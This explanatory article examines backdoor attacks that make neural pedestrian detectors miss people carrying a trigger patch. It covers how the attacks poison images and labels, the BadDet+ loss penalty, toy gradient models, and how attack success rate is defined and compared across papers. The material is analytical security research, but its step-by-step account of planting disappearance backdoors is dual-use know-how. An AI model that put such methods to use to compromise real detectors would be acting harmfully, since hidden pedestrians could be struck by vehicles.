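# Backdoor attacks on pedestrian detectors: trigger patches, label flipping and the attack success rate

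## What is a pedestrian detector, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

A pedestrian detector is a program that marks the people in a camera image. Driver-assistance systems, automated cars and surveillance cameras use such detectors. Nearly all current ones are neural networks trained on photographs in which human annotators have drawn a rectangle around each person. In a backdoor attack, the attacker manipulates this training so that the detector works normally on ordinary images but fails in a chosen way whenever a particular visible pattern, called the trigger patch, appears. The patch might be a coloured square or a printed shirt. In the form of attack most dangerous to pedestrians, the detector stops reporting anyone who carries the patch.

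Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, place detection in the middle of a modular driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) collect raw data. A perception layer, which includes the detector, recognises and locates objects, and a decision layer then chooses how to drive. Other systems use one large model that goes from sensor data straight to a driving decision, and these may not produce the separate list of pedestrians that research on backdoored detectors relies on.

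### From boxes to hits and misses

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write each entry in the list as a class, a box and a score. The class comes from a fixed set, such as "person" or "car". The box is a rectangle, given by the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. The score is the network's confidence in the prediction, from 0 to 1. Whoever runs the detector picks a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and discards every box that scores lower. At that threshold, a person whose box scores 0.49 is missing from the output that the rest of the system receives.

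An evaluator then compares the remaining boxes with the annotators' boxes, the "ground truth", using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotated pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels sideways, shares 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels the two boxes cover, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 15 pixels, the boxes share 2,500 of 5,500 pixels and the IoU drops to 0.45. Under the common IoU threshold of 0.5, the smaller shift counts as a hit and the larger one as a miss, although anyone looking at the picture would say the detector had found the person both times. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), a study of radar images, encountered this problem and also reported results at a threshold of 0.25.

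Under the usual rule, stated in *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a prediction matches an object if the IoU reaches the threshold and the two classes agree. Evaluators also match each annotated object to at most one prediction, so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error.

Detectors differ in how they produce their short final list of boxes. Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the standard example, first propose regions that might contain an object of any kind, then classify each region and adjust its box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and FCOS predict boxes and class scores directly, in a single pass. A newer family uses the transformer, the attention-based architecture behind language models. DINO, a detector from this family, recurs in backdoor research. Detectors can generate a very large number of candidate boxes along the way; Zeng and colleagues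 mention about 20,000 inside Faster R-CNN. Both Faster R-CNN and YOLO therefore finish with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box in each group of heavily overlapping boxes and deletes the others.

All of these designs need a way to mark a candidate box as background, because most boxes cover road, sky or wall. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that detectors do this in two ways. Some have an explicit background class that competes with "person" and "car". Others have no such class and treat a box as background when its scores for all the real classes are low. Either way, a detector can find the right region and still miss the pedestrian if it treats the box as background.

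### Precision, recall and average precision

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. With TP for true positives (hits), FP for false positives (wrong boxes) and FN for false negatives (objects missed):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Neither formula counts true negatives, the places where the detector rightly reported nothing, since an image contains no definite number of them.

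In this invented example, a street scene contains five pedestrians, A to E, and the detector returns six "person" boxes. The boxes are ranked below by score and matched to pedestrians at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Score | What the box covers | Verdict | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pedestrian A | hit | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Pedestrian B | hit | 1.00 | 0.40 |
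| 0.70 | Pedestrian C | hit | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | A signpost | false positive | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | Pedestrian D | hit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | Pedestrian E, IoU 0.45 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.80 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, only the first four boxes remain. Precision is 0.75, and recall is 0.60 because the system has missed two of the five people. At a threshold of 0.25, all six boxes remain, recall rises to 0.80 and precision falls to 0.67. As *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains, a lower threshold usually finds more objects but lets in more errors. Pedestrian E counts against the detector twice, as a wrong box and as a missed person.

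Average precision (AP) covers all confidence thresholds, so there is no need to choose one. It is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. In the example, each pedestrian found adds 0.2 to recall, at precisions of 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, and the fifth pedestrian adds nothing, so AP is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.76. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. If the same detector had an AP of 0.90 on cars and 0.68 on bicycles, its mAP would be 0.78.

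Two published mAP figures may not be comparable. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that Pascal VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, whereas COCO, which has 80 classes, also uses stricter thresholds, in steps up to 0.95. Slightly loose boxes therefore lower a detector's mAP much more under the COCO measure than under the VOC one. The clean-trained detectors that Dunnett and colleagues used as COCO baselines had mAPs of 37.0% (Faster R-CNN), 39.2% (FCOS) and 50.4% (DINO).

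A vehicle runs at one confidence threshold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that average precision is useful for comparing algorithms but gives limited information about how any particular configuration performs. In the invented scene, the detector has an mAP of 0.78 and misses two people.

### From BadNets to BadDet

The modern idea of a backdoor in a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a user who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A malicious trainer wants the network to pass this check but give a different answer from an honestly trained network whenever the input contains the trigger. The check can't show whether the network has such a backdoor, because the user's held-out images don't contain the trigger.

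Their first demonstration used handwritten digits. They added copies of training images with one bright pixel in the corner, gave the copies false labels, and retrained the network. Across 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of the marked images.

In a second demonstration, Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker's design. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network trained on clean data. But with one of the three stickers, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from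 88.3% to 76.3%. Gu and colleagues also tested a single photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it stuck on it, which the network labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Physical triggers may not always work this well, since Dunnett and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which detectors trained on digitally pasted triggers generalised poorly to physical ones.

This literature included a detector from the start, but the attack on it changed only what kind of sign the network reported. The network's region classifier also had an output for "not a traffic sign", which no one targeted. Early in 2022, *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) attacked detectors of general objects, using everyday items as triggers that made the detector miss whatever carried them. Later that year, *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the terms that most subsequent work uses.

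BadDet describes four types of attack. In an object generation attack, the patch makes the detector report an object that does not exist, such as a phantom person on a motorway who causes a car to brake. A regional misclassification attack changes the class of the object carrying the patch, so a surveillance system might mistake an intruding car for an authorised person. In a global misclassification attack, a single patch in the corner of the image changes the class of every object in the scene. An object disappearance attack makes the detector output no box for the object with the patch. In each case, the attacker changes the training labels to match the goal, which for disappearance means deleting the patched person's box.

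Newer papers tend to merge the two misclassification goals, as Zeng and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues add scene-level attacks, in which one trigger disrupts the detection of every object in view. Dunnett and colleagues distinguish disappearance attacks that remove one class of object from those that remove anything bearing the patch. They also observe that, given how detectors treat background, disappearance is misclassification with "background" as the wrong class.

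For pedestrians, disappearance matters most because it leaves the later stages of the system with nothing from the camera to avoid or double-check. If the detector calls a pedestrian a signpost, the box is still there, and planning software can still steer around it, though it may wrongly treat it as stationary. A phantom pedestrian can cause a crash through needless braking, but the people inside the car can at least see it react. Chan and colleagues give disappearance as the case in which the car hits the person in front of it. Whether other sensors would catch the error depends on the vehicle.

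Disappearance is also easy to overlook in a summary score. Chan and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC, put patches on the people in the test images and scored the output against the true labels. AP for "person" was 27.1%, compared with 76.6% on the same images without patches. The mAP is an average over 20 classes, so this drop of nearly 50 points in one class lowered it only from 76.7% to 74.5%.

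### Adversarial patches and bad labels

A printed pattern can also hide people from a detector that has no backdoor. To make such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, the attacker searches for one that confuses a normally trained model. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes them as deployment-time attacks and classes backdoors as poisoning, which happens during training. The search determines what an adversarial patch looks like, whereas an attacker who controls the training can choose almost any trigger, including one that looks ordinary to a passer-by.

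Testing the same patched images on a clean-trained detector shows whether a backdoor is causing the missed detections. If the clean-trained detector also misses the patched people, the patch is adversarial or covers too much of the body. Chan and colleagues made this comparison and found that their clean-trained detectors missed fewer than 5% of the objects because of the patch.

Bad labelling can also damage a detector without creating a backdoor. If annotators leave many pedestrians without boxes, or an attacker deletes boxes without using a patch, the detector may get worse at finding people in general. NIST notes that such indiscriminate damage usually shows up in ordinary measures such as precision and recall. A backdoor's damage depends on the trigger, so an experimenter has to test the detector both with and without the trigger to identify one. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which concerns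 sound recordings, describes an attack meant to make a network classify trucks as cars whenever a patch was present. The network misclassified 94.87% of the patched trucks, which would have looked like a successful backdoor if reported alone, but it also misclassified exactly 94.87% of the unpatched ones. The patch contributed nothing. The training set held only about 182 trucks, and the attacker had relabelled roughly a quarter of them.

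### What the attacker controls

Attacks with the same name can assume attackers with very different capabilities. The weakest attacker can alter only the images, and the labels stay correct. NIST calls this the clean-label setting and judges it more realistic, though such attacks typically need more poisoned samples. Dunnett and colleagues describe a 2023 disappearance attack of this kind, which places triggers in the background of training images so that the network learns to associate the pattern with the absence of an object. *Mirage* (2026) applies the clean-label approach to lidar. It puts the trigger on cars in the training data, without changing any labels, so that the detector will mistake a pedestrian or cyclist beside the same trigger for a car.

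Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who can change images and labels but does not interfere with the training process. This attacker might publish a doctored dataset online and wait for someone to use it. Zeng and colleagues treat data poisoning as the main route of attack.

The strongest attacker runs the training or supplies the finished network. Gu and colleagues let their malicious trainer change any setting, or even write the network's weights by hand. They also tested what happens when a user downloads a backdoored network and retrains part of it for a new task. After retraining on clean Swedish traffic signs, the network scored 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, so the backdoor had partly survived. Dunnett and colleagues use their control of training to add a penalty, to the quantity that training minimises, for recognising any object that bears the trigger. They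 justify assuming this control by arguing that companies often outsource training or start from networks that others have trained, and that altering the data alone does not reliably plant backdoors in detectors.

All of these attackers must also get the patch in front of the camera later, which is why NIST singles out backdoors as the attacks that need control of both training and test data. A success rate from Dunnett and colleagues' method therefore overstates the danger to a company that trains its own detector on downloaded images, but it is the relevant figure for a company that buys a trained detector from a supplier it cannot audit.

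## How do a patch and a changed label teach the detector to miss a person?

In a hypothetical training photograph, an annotator has drawn separate boxes around two pedestrians, Ana and Ben, and a parked car. To turn the photograph into a poisoned example for a disappearance attack, the attacker edits the pixels and then the list of boxes.

Chan and colleagues write the change to the pixels as a blend:

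x_poisoned = α × x_trigger + (1 − α) × x

Here x is the original image, x_trigger is the patch, and α sets how strongly the patch shows. Outside the patch, α is 0 and the image is unchanged. Inside the patch, Chan and colleagues used a chessboard pattern with an α of 0.5, so a pixel with a brightness of 200 drops to 100 under a black square. An α of 1 would cover the original pixels completely. The chessboard was 29 by 29 pixels, in the top-left corner of each person's box.

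Chan and colleagues patched every person in a chosen image and deleted every person's box, so this photograph would keep only the box around the car. In BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues patched only one object per image, so if they patched Ana, Ben would keep his box. Their patch is a blue square whose side is a tenth of the object's shorter dimension. Ana's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, so her square would be 4 pixels across, the smallest they allow.

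The edited photograph then joins the rest of the training set, and the training program handles it like any other. The detector produces candidate boxes and their class scores. A matching step assigns each candidate to an annotated object or to background. The program then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the annotations. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) splits this loss into a part for wrong classes and a part for badly placed boxes. Finally, the program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

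With Ana's box gone, the candidate boxes that cover her have no annotation to match, so they count as background. Only matched candidates contribute to the placement part of the loss, so the positions of these boxes no longer affect it. The class part still applies, and it penalizes a high "person" score over Ana just as it would over a hedge.

The clean images pull the other way. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the combined objective as a sum:

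minimise over θ: Σ_clean L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f_θ(T(x)), η(y))

Here f is the detector, θ its weights, L the loss, and y the true annotations. T adds the patch and η alters the annotations. To make both sums small, the detector has to detect people in clean images and miss patched people in poisoned ones. The patch is the only consistent difference between the two sets of images.

### What "label flipping" can mean

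The phrase comes from classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image. A pedestrian classifier takes a small crop of a street scene and outputs yes or no, and flipping the label turns a "yes" into a "no". A detector's annotations contain more than that, so an attacker has several ways to change them. Here is what each would do to Ana's, written as class, centre, width and height:

| Change | Before | After |
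|---|---|---|
| Flip in a yes/no classifier | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| New class | person, (300, 200), 40, 100 | signpost, (300, 200), 40, 100 |
| Deleted box | person, (300, 200), 40, 100 | no entry |
| Zero-size box | person, (300, 200), 40, 100 | person, (300, 200), 0, 0 |

In a yes/no classifier, flipping the labels of patched images trains a single score to fall when the patch is present. A classifier has no boxes, so it can't produce duplicate or misplaced ones. Some attacks on classifiers flip labels without editing images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines one such method, called FLIP. Its label changes can also involve classes other than the two being confused. When FLIP changed 1,500 labels to get trucks classified as deer, 1,297 of the images were trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer".

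Changing a box's class label trains the detector to find the object but misclassify it. Chan and colleagues use this edit in their misclassification attacks. But a detector can report several boxes for one object, and Dunnett and colleagues found that it often still reported the original class alongside the false one. If a car receives both a "signpost" box and a "person" box for Ana, it has still detected her as a person. In *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, Shin (2024) was concerned that the network would learn to create a new box wherever the trigger appears, so he sometimes applied the trigger to the whole image and changed every label in it.

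Deleting the box, as Chan and colleagues do in their disappearance attack, gives the detector no false object to learn. But the training signal is weak, because Ana's region becomes one of thousands that count as background.

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes its attack as removing boxes, but its formula sets a box's width and height to zero and keeps its centre and class. The effect depends on how the detector matches candidates to annotations during training. A box without area can't overlap anything, so a detector that requires overlap may leave it unmatched, which would be close to deleting it. A detector that pairs every annotation with some candidate would instead learn to output a "person" box shrunk towards a point.

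When Dunnett and colleagues re-tested this attack in 2026, they saw duplicate boxes on patched objects and phantom boxes beside them. They think the zero-size annotated boxes probably caused these errors. They also tried deleting the annotated boxes instead. With DINO, which pairs every annotation with a candidate, deletion raised the share of patched traffic signs that the detector missed from 28% to 94%. But on COCO's everyday objects, both versions made DINO miss about 97%, so zero-size boxes don't always weaken the attack.

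Clean-label disappearance attacks, such as the one in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), leave all the labels alone.

### A toy model of the patch

A network computes its "person" score from a logit, a number that can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns the logit z into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, +3 gives 0.95 and −3 gives 0.05.

Suppose that, for a candidate box over a person, the logit is

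z = a + w × patch

where "patch" is 1 if the network sees the patch and 0 if it doesn't. Before the poisoning, a is 3 and w is 0, so everyone scores 0.95. The usual loss for such a score p is the log loss: −log p if the label is "person", and −log(1 − p) if it is "background".

| Candidate box over | Label | Logit | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person without a patch | person | +3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
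| A patched person, w = 0 | background | +3 | 0.95 | 3.05 |
| A patched person, w = −6 | background | −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Before w changes, the log loss on a patched person is about sixty times the loss on a clean one. Training reduces the loss by gradient descent, and the gradient with respect to the logit is the score minus the target. That gradient is 0.95 for each patched person, which lowers the logit, and −0.05 for each clean person, which raises it.

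The downward push acts on a as well as w, because both contribute to a patched person's logit. If 20% of the people are patched, the average push on a is at first 0.2 × 0.95 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15 downwards, so clean people's scores start to fall too. As w becomes more negative, the error on patched people shrinks. By the time w reaches −6, with a at 3, each patched person pushes a down by only 0.05. Each clean person pushes it up by the same amount, and there are four times as many of them, so the net push on a is now upwards. Clean people have no effect on w, so nothing pushes it back up, and this large negative w is the backdoor. In this model the loss would keep falling indefinitely as a and w grew in magnitude, so −6 is just a point where training might stop.

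Real detectors behave similarly. Chan and colleagues say that the patch "offsets" the person's features. In their disappearance experiments, "person" boxes had average scores above 0.75 without the patch. The boxes that vanished had average scores below 0.22, and over 80% of them scored below 0.15. These figures cover only the successful cases, but in those cases the scores usually fell far below the 0.5 threshold.

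The toy model is too simple because it subtracts the same amount from every person's logit. An unusually clear pedestrian with a logit of +7 would still have +1 after the subtraction, which gives a score of 0.73, so the detector would find her. A network with many layers can make the patch's effect depend on what surrounds it, but it has to learn to do so for people of every size and pose. Chan and colleagues suggest that this is why making people disappear worked less often than making the detector report a phantom object, a task that only requires the network to recognise the patch.

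### When the network cannot read the patch

Now suppose that the patch covers too few pixels for the network to pick it up. Patched and clean people look the same to it, so it has to give them all the same score, p. If 20% of them have flipped labels, the average loss is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest where 0.8 / p = 0.2 / (1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. Everyone now scores 0.8, patched or not, because 80% of similar-looking people are labelled "person". The detector still finds them all at a confidence threshold of 0.5, but misses them all at 0.85. Ordinary annotation mistakes have the same effect on a smaller scale. Luo and colleagues remark that missing boxes are common, particularly in images with many objects.

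By this argument, flipping labels at random should do little damage at a threshold of 0.5 until about half of them are wrong. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021) reported roughly this for a classifier that separates real faces from fake ones. An attacker who only flipped labels had to change more than about 40% of them, and at 50% the classifier classified every face as real. When the attacker also added a trigger to the images, poisoning 5% of them was enough to make it classify every face with the trigger as real.

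The calculation assumes that the network can already distinguish people from everything else. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, flipping about 26% of the truck labels should have left trucks with a score of around 0.74, but the network failed on both patched and unpatched trucks. According to the paper, the roughly 135 correctly labelled trucks left were too few for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. Flipping labels might cause the same failure for pedestrians who are rare in the training data, such as wheelchair users.

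Some evidence suggests that poisoned labels also affect a detector's output on clean images. Wang and colleagues ran 800 clean COCO images through Faster R-CNN detectors and counted the predicted classes before non-maximum suppression. The clean-trained detector predicted classes in roughly the proportions of its training data, while the backdoored detector deviated from those proportions in several classes. However, that backdoor filled whole scenes with false objects, and one that only hides patched pedestrians might affect predictions on clean images much less.

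The trigger must be detectable to the network, but not necessarily to a person. Shin used a trigger too faint for people to notice and gave the clean and triggered versions of his images equal weight in training. If the network had been unable to tell them apart, the contradictory labels could have lowered the scores for people without the trigger to about 0.5. But Faster R-CNN's clean mAP fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%, so the network must have detected the pattern.

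### Background as the wrong class

Disappearance may count as misclassification into background, as Dunnett and colleagues observe, but it is harder to cause than a false class. In their paper on repair, they explain that misclassification requires one wrong class to rise above the confidence threshold, whereas disappearance requires every real class to stay below it. This must hold for every candidate box over the person. If twelve candidate boxes cover Ana and the scores of eleven fall to 0.05 while the last stays at 0.55, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports her.

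Deleting Ana's box pushes the scores of all twelve candidates down, but the push is weak compared with the combined effect of the rest of the image. Suppose 10,000 other background candidates each have an error of 0.001. Their errors add up to 10, while a single confident candidate over Ana contributes 0.95. Dunnett and colleagues call this dilution. If the gradient from the rest of the image is three times as long as the gradient from Ana's candidates and at right angles to it, the combined step points 72 degrees away from the direction that would lower her score fastest.

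BadDet+ gets around dilution by adding a penalty to the loss:

P = Σ −log[1 − σ(z_j,y − τ)]

The sum runs over every pair of a patched object i and a candidate box j whose IoU with that object exceeds a threshold ρ. The symbols are:

- y, the true class of object i, here "person";
- z_j,y, the logit that candidate j gives to that class;
- τ, a confidence boundary on the logit scale;
- σ, the sigmoid function from the toy model.

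The published version also has a marker, m, which is 1 for objects with a patch and 0 for the rest, so clean objects add nothing to the sum. The full training loss is L_det + λP, where L_det is the detector's ordinary loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty P.

With τ = 0, the penalty is the log loss for a background label, so a logit of +3 gives a penalty of 3.05 and a logit of −3 gives 0.05, as in the toy model. Unlike the ordinary loss, it covers only candidates that overlap a patched object, and it has its own weight, so the rest of the background can't outweigh it. Its gradient, σ(z − τ), never exceeds 1, so the penalty is more like a steady slope than the wall Dunnett and colleagues describe, and it flattens out once the logit is well below τ.

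The formula suits detectors that score each class separately. Faster R-CNN makes its classes compete, so that raising one score lowers the others, and for this case Dunnett and colleagues replace z with the log-odds of the true class against all its rivals:

s = z_y − log Σ e^z_c, summed over the other classes c

If "person" has a logit of 3 and the other two classes have logits of 1 and 0, then s is 3 − log(e + 1) = 1.69. This gives a score of 0.84, lower than the 0.95 that a logit of 3 would give on its own.

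They also offer a theoretical argument that the penalty leaves clean detection intact. It assumes that the features the network extracts stay fixed, that the last layer is linear, and that the patch's features are unrelated to those of clean objects. Even under these assumptions the argument has a gap. They treat the penalty as acting only on the patch's features, but the gradient given in the same appendix involves everything the network extracts from the candidate box, including the features that make Ana look like a person. Clean people share those features, just as they share *a* in the toy model, so ordinary training on clean images has to repair the damage, and it doesn't always do so completely. On COCO, FCOS's clean mAP was 38.0% with the backdoor and 39.2% without it, while DINO's was 44.4% with it and 50.4% without it.

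### One match or several

The matching rule partly determines how many candidates the attack has to suppress. Suppose that ten candidates overlap Ana in a clean image. FCOS and Faster R-CNN can match several of them to her during training, so the detector is trained to score several highly for "person", and non-maximum suppression later removes the surplus. DINO belongs to a family of detectors that, according to Liu and colleagues, predict a set of objects directly, without this step. It matches one candidate to Ana and trains the other nine as background.

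Dunnett and colleagues use this difference to explain the leftover "person" boxes in misclassification attacks. When each object is matched to one prediction, the class loss for a relabelled person falls on that prediction alone, and the original label tends to disappear. When each object is matched to several, the loss is spread over many overlapping predictions, any of which can keep the "person" label.

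Something similar may apply when the attacker deletes the box. In DINO, nine of the ten candidates over Ana already count as background, so only one has to change. In FCOS, the attack may need to change most of them. Deletion alone made DINO miss 97% of patched COCO objects, compared with 35% for FCOS and 40% for Faster R-CNN, which would fit this explanation. Dunnett and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. They say dilution makes disappearance the harder attack on all the architectures.

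Dunnett and colleagues also count YOLO as a one-to-one detector, which is doubtful for YOLOv5, the version they tested, because its standard training code can match several candidates to the same object. Their other explanation, based on the loss function, is more convincing. YOLO uses plain log loss for every class, so when the attacker relabels a patched object, training already pushes the score for its original class down strongly. The BadDet+ penalty largely repeats this and can push scores to extremes. They set λ to 0.001 for YOLO and to 1 for the other three detectors.

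FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which gives less weight to candidates that the detector already handles well. In its common form, it multiplies the log loss of a background candidate by the square of its score. A patched person who is treated as background and scores 0.95 keeps 90% of her log loss, so early in training she counts for much more than an easy background candidate. Once her score drops to 0.3, she keeps only 9%, and training lowers her score more slowly. That may be enough for an attacker, since 0.3 is already below the usual detection threshold.

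Focal loss also lowers the best common score when the detector can't detect the patch. With 20% of the labels flipped and no extra weighting between classes, that score is about 0.63 instead of 0.8, so clean people end up closer to the threshold even though the labels are no worse.

### People who overlap

Pedestrians often walk in groups, so their boxes overlap. Suppose Ana's box runs from 280 to 320 pixels across the image and Ben's runs from 305 to 345. If the attacker puts a patch on Ana at pixel 310, it lies inside both boxes. If the attacker then deletes Ana's box and keeps Ben's, the detector is trained to treat the patch as evidence for background in Ana's candidate box, even though the same patch also appears in Ben's, which is still correctly labelled as a person.

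Shin noticed this conflict and resolved it by adding the trigger to every box that overlapped a patched one, then to every box that overlapped those, and so on, deleting the annotations of all the patched boxes. This makes the labels consistent, but in a dense crowd the chain can reach everyone. It also removes the examples that would train the detector to keep reporting an unpatched person who overlaps a patched one. Chan and colleagues patch every person in the image, which has the same drawback. A detector trained in either way might therefore miss Ben as well as Ana when he walks close beside her, even though he has no patch.

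The BadDet+ penalty can also affect bystanders. If Ben's box is the same size as Ana's and 10 pixels to one side, their IoU is 0.6. With ρ at 0.5, a correct "person" box for Ben overlaps Ana's enough to incur the penalty. The ordinary loss still rewards that box because Ben's annotation is intact, so whether the detector learns to detect him depends on λ and on how many such pairs the training images contain.

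## How is attack success rate computed when a pedestrian vanishes?

To test a backdoored detector, an experimenter runs it on the same photographs twice, first as they are and then with the patch on the people in them. For a disappearance attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = patched pedestrians that the detector misses / patched pedestrians in the test

The attack success rate is the fraction of tested pedestrians that the detector misses. Whether a pedestrian counts as missed depends on the confidence and IoU thresholds, and the tested pedestrians may be all those annotated or only those the detector finds without the patch.

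In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 annotated pedestrians, a backdoored detector finds 880 without the patch. With the patch, it finds 132 of those 880 and no one else. A clean-trained detector of the same architecture finds 900 without the patch and 864 of those 900 with it.

| Outcome | Backdoored detector | Clean-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Found both times | 132 | 864 |
| Found only without the patch | 748 | 36 |
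| Found only with the patch | 0 | 0 |
| Missed both times | 120 | 100 |

Without the patch, the backdoored detector misses 120 of the 1,000 people. With the patch, it misses those 120 and 748 more, so the ASR over all 1,000 people is 868/1,000, or 86.8%. Over only the 880 people it detects without the patch, the ASR is 748/880, or 85.0%.

### Two published definitions

Chan and colleagues defined ASR for BadDet in 2022, and Dunnett and colleagues defined a version called ASR@50 for BadDet+ in 2026. They agree on little except the IoU threshold:

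| Choice | Chan and colleagues: ASR | Dunnett and colleagues: ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.5 | none stated |
| IoU threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What counts as success | a "person" box disappears, or its score drops from above 0.5 to below | no box of the object's original class matches it |
| Denominator | "person" boxes in the clean test set | all annotated objects large enough for the patch |
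| Patches per test image | one on every person | one in total |

In the BadDet denominator, "boxes in the clean test set" could mean the boxes that annotators drew or the boxes that the detector produced. The numerator counts only boxes that vanished, 748 in the invented example, so the ASR would be 748 / 1,000 = 74.8% on the first reading and 748 / 880 = 85.0% on the second. The earlier calculation gave 86.8% for the same detector and images.

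### Which pedestrians count

The two main versions are close in the example because the detector finds most people to begin with. If the patch never helps the detector find anyone, they are related by

1 − ASR (all) = clean recall × (1 − ASR (first found))

where clean recall is the share of people found without the patch. Here 0.132 = 0.88 × 0.15. Now take a detector that finds only 60% of people without the patch and loses half of those with it. Its ASR is 50% among the people it first found and 70% among all of them. The clean-trained detector in the example, which nobody attacked, has an ASR of 13.6% over all 1,000 people, mostly because it misses 100 of them with or without a patch.

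The all-people figure measures how often the detector would miss a person wearing the patch, but it is a poor measure of the patch's own effect. The first-found figure measures that effect better. *Attacking by Aligning* uses it, applying the patch only to objects that the same detector found and classified correctly without it.

The first-found version can also mislead, because it counts the people a detector loses and ignores those it gains. Almost any change to an image can move people who score near the confidence threshold from one side of it to the other. Suppose a harmless sticker makes a detector lose 30 of the 900 people it had found and find 30 it had missed. The detector still finds 900 people, but the first-found ASR is 3.3%. Publishing all four counts, as in the first table, lets readers see both the losses and the gains.

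The minimum patch size also determines which pedestrians are included in the test. Dunnett and colleagues allow no patch smaller than Ana's 4-pixel square, so their test excludes every pedestrian narrower than her 40 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 100 pixels tall at a distance of 17 metres. If she has Ana's proportions, she is 40 pixels wide at that distance, and any farther away she is excluded from the denominator of the attack success rate.

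*Attacking by Aligning* is stricter still, requiring the object's box to be at least five times as wide and five times as tall as the patch. For a patch 30 pixels across, the size used in most of its comparisons, the box must be at least 150 pixels wide and 150 pixels tall. Someone shaped like Ana would have to stand within about 4.5 metres of the same camera. The rule sensibly stops the patch from covering much of the object, but it means the resulting ASR is measured on large, easily visible objects.

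These exclusions can greatly change the ASR. Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 88.2% on Pascal VOC and 62.8% on COCO, a difference they attributed to COCO's many small objects. Dunnett and colleagues re-tested that attack on COCO with their size limit and measured 99.48%. They also used a different patch and training set-up, so the size limit may explain only part of the gap. Even so, the two COCO figures are not directly comparable because they cover different populations of objects.

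### When a box counts as gone

Under the BadDet definition, a pedestrian has vanished whether the score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 or from 0.95 to 0.01. An ASR made up of the first kind of case would fall sharply if the vehicle's engineers lowered the confidence threshold slightly. In BadDet's own results, however, over 80% of the vanished boxes scored below 0.15, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 would have recovered fewer than a fifth of them and caused many more false alarms.

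The reader can't make this check for ASR@50, because the "50" refers to IoU and the definition gives no confidence threshold. Some threshold presumably applied, since a detector that reports every candidate box, however low its score, would rarely miss anyone. PyTorch's standard Faster R-CNN uses a threshold of 0.05 by default. An ASR of 98% at that threshold would be a much stronger result than 98% at 0.5, because it would mean that hardly any patched object had a detection scoring even above 0.05.

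The IoU threshold can also make a detected person count as vanished. At a threshold of 0.5, a "person" box 15 pixels to one side of Ana is a miss. Raising the threshold can therefore only raise the all-people ASR of a disappearance attack. It can only lower the ASR of a misclassification attack, which succeeds when a box of the false class overlaps the object enough to meet the threshold.

Dunnett and colleagues measured the ASR of BadDet+ misclassification attacks at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The ASR stayed stable up to 0.8 and then fell, so most of the false-class boxes fitted their objects well. For disappearance attacks, lowering the threshold below 0.5 would be more informative. If many "vanished" pedestrians were detected at a threshold of 0.3, the attack would be displacing boxes more than removing them.

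ASR@50 counts a patched pedestrian as having disappeared if no box of the original class matches, even if the detector labels the person a dog. In that case, a planner would still receive a box in the right place. The share of patched people with no matching box of any class would separate disappearances from misclassifications, and is arguably the more important number for a vehicle.

### One patch or several

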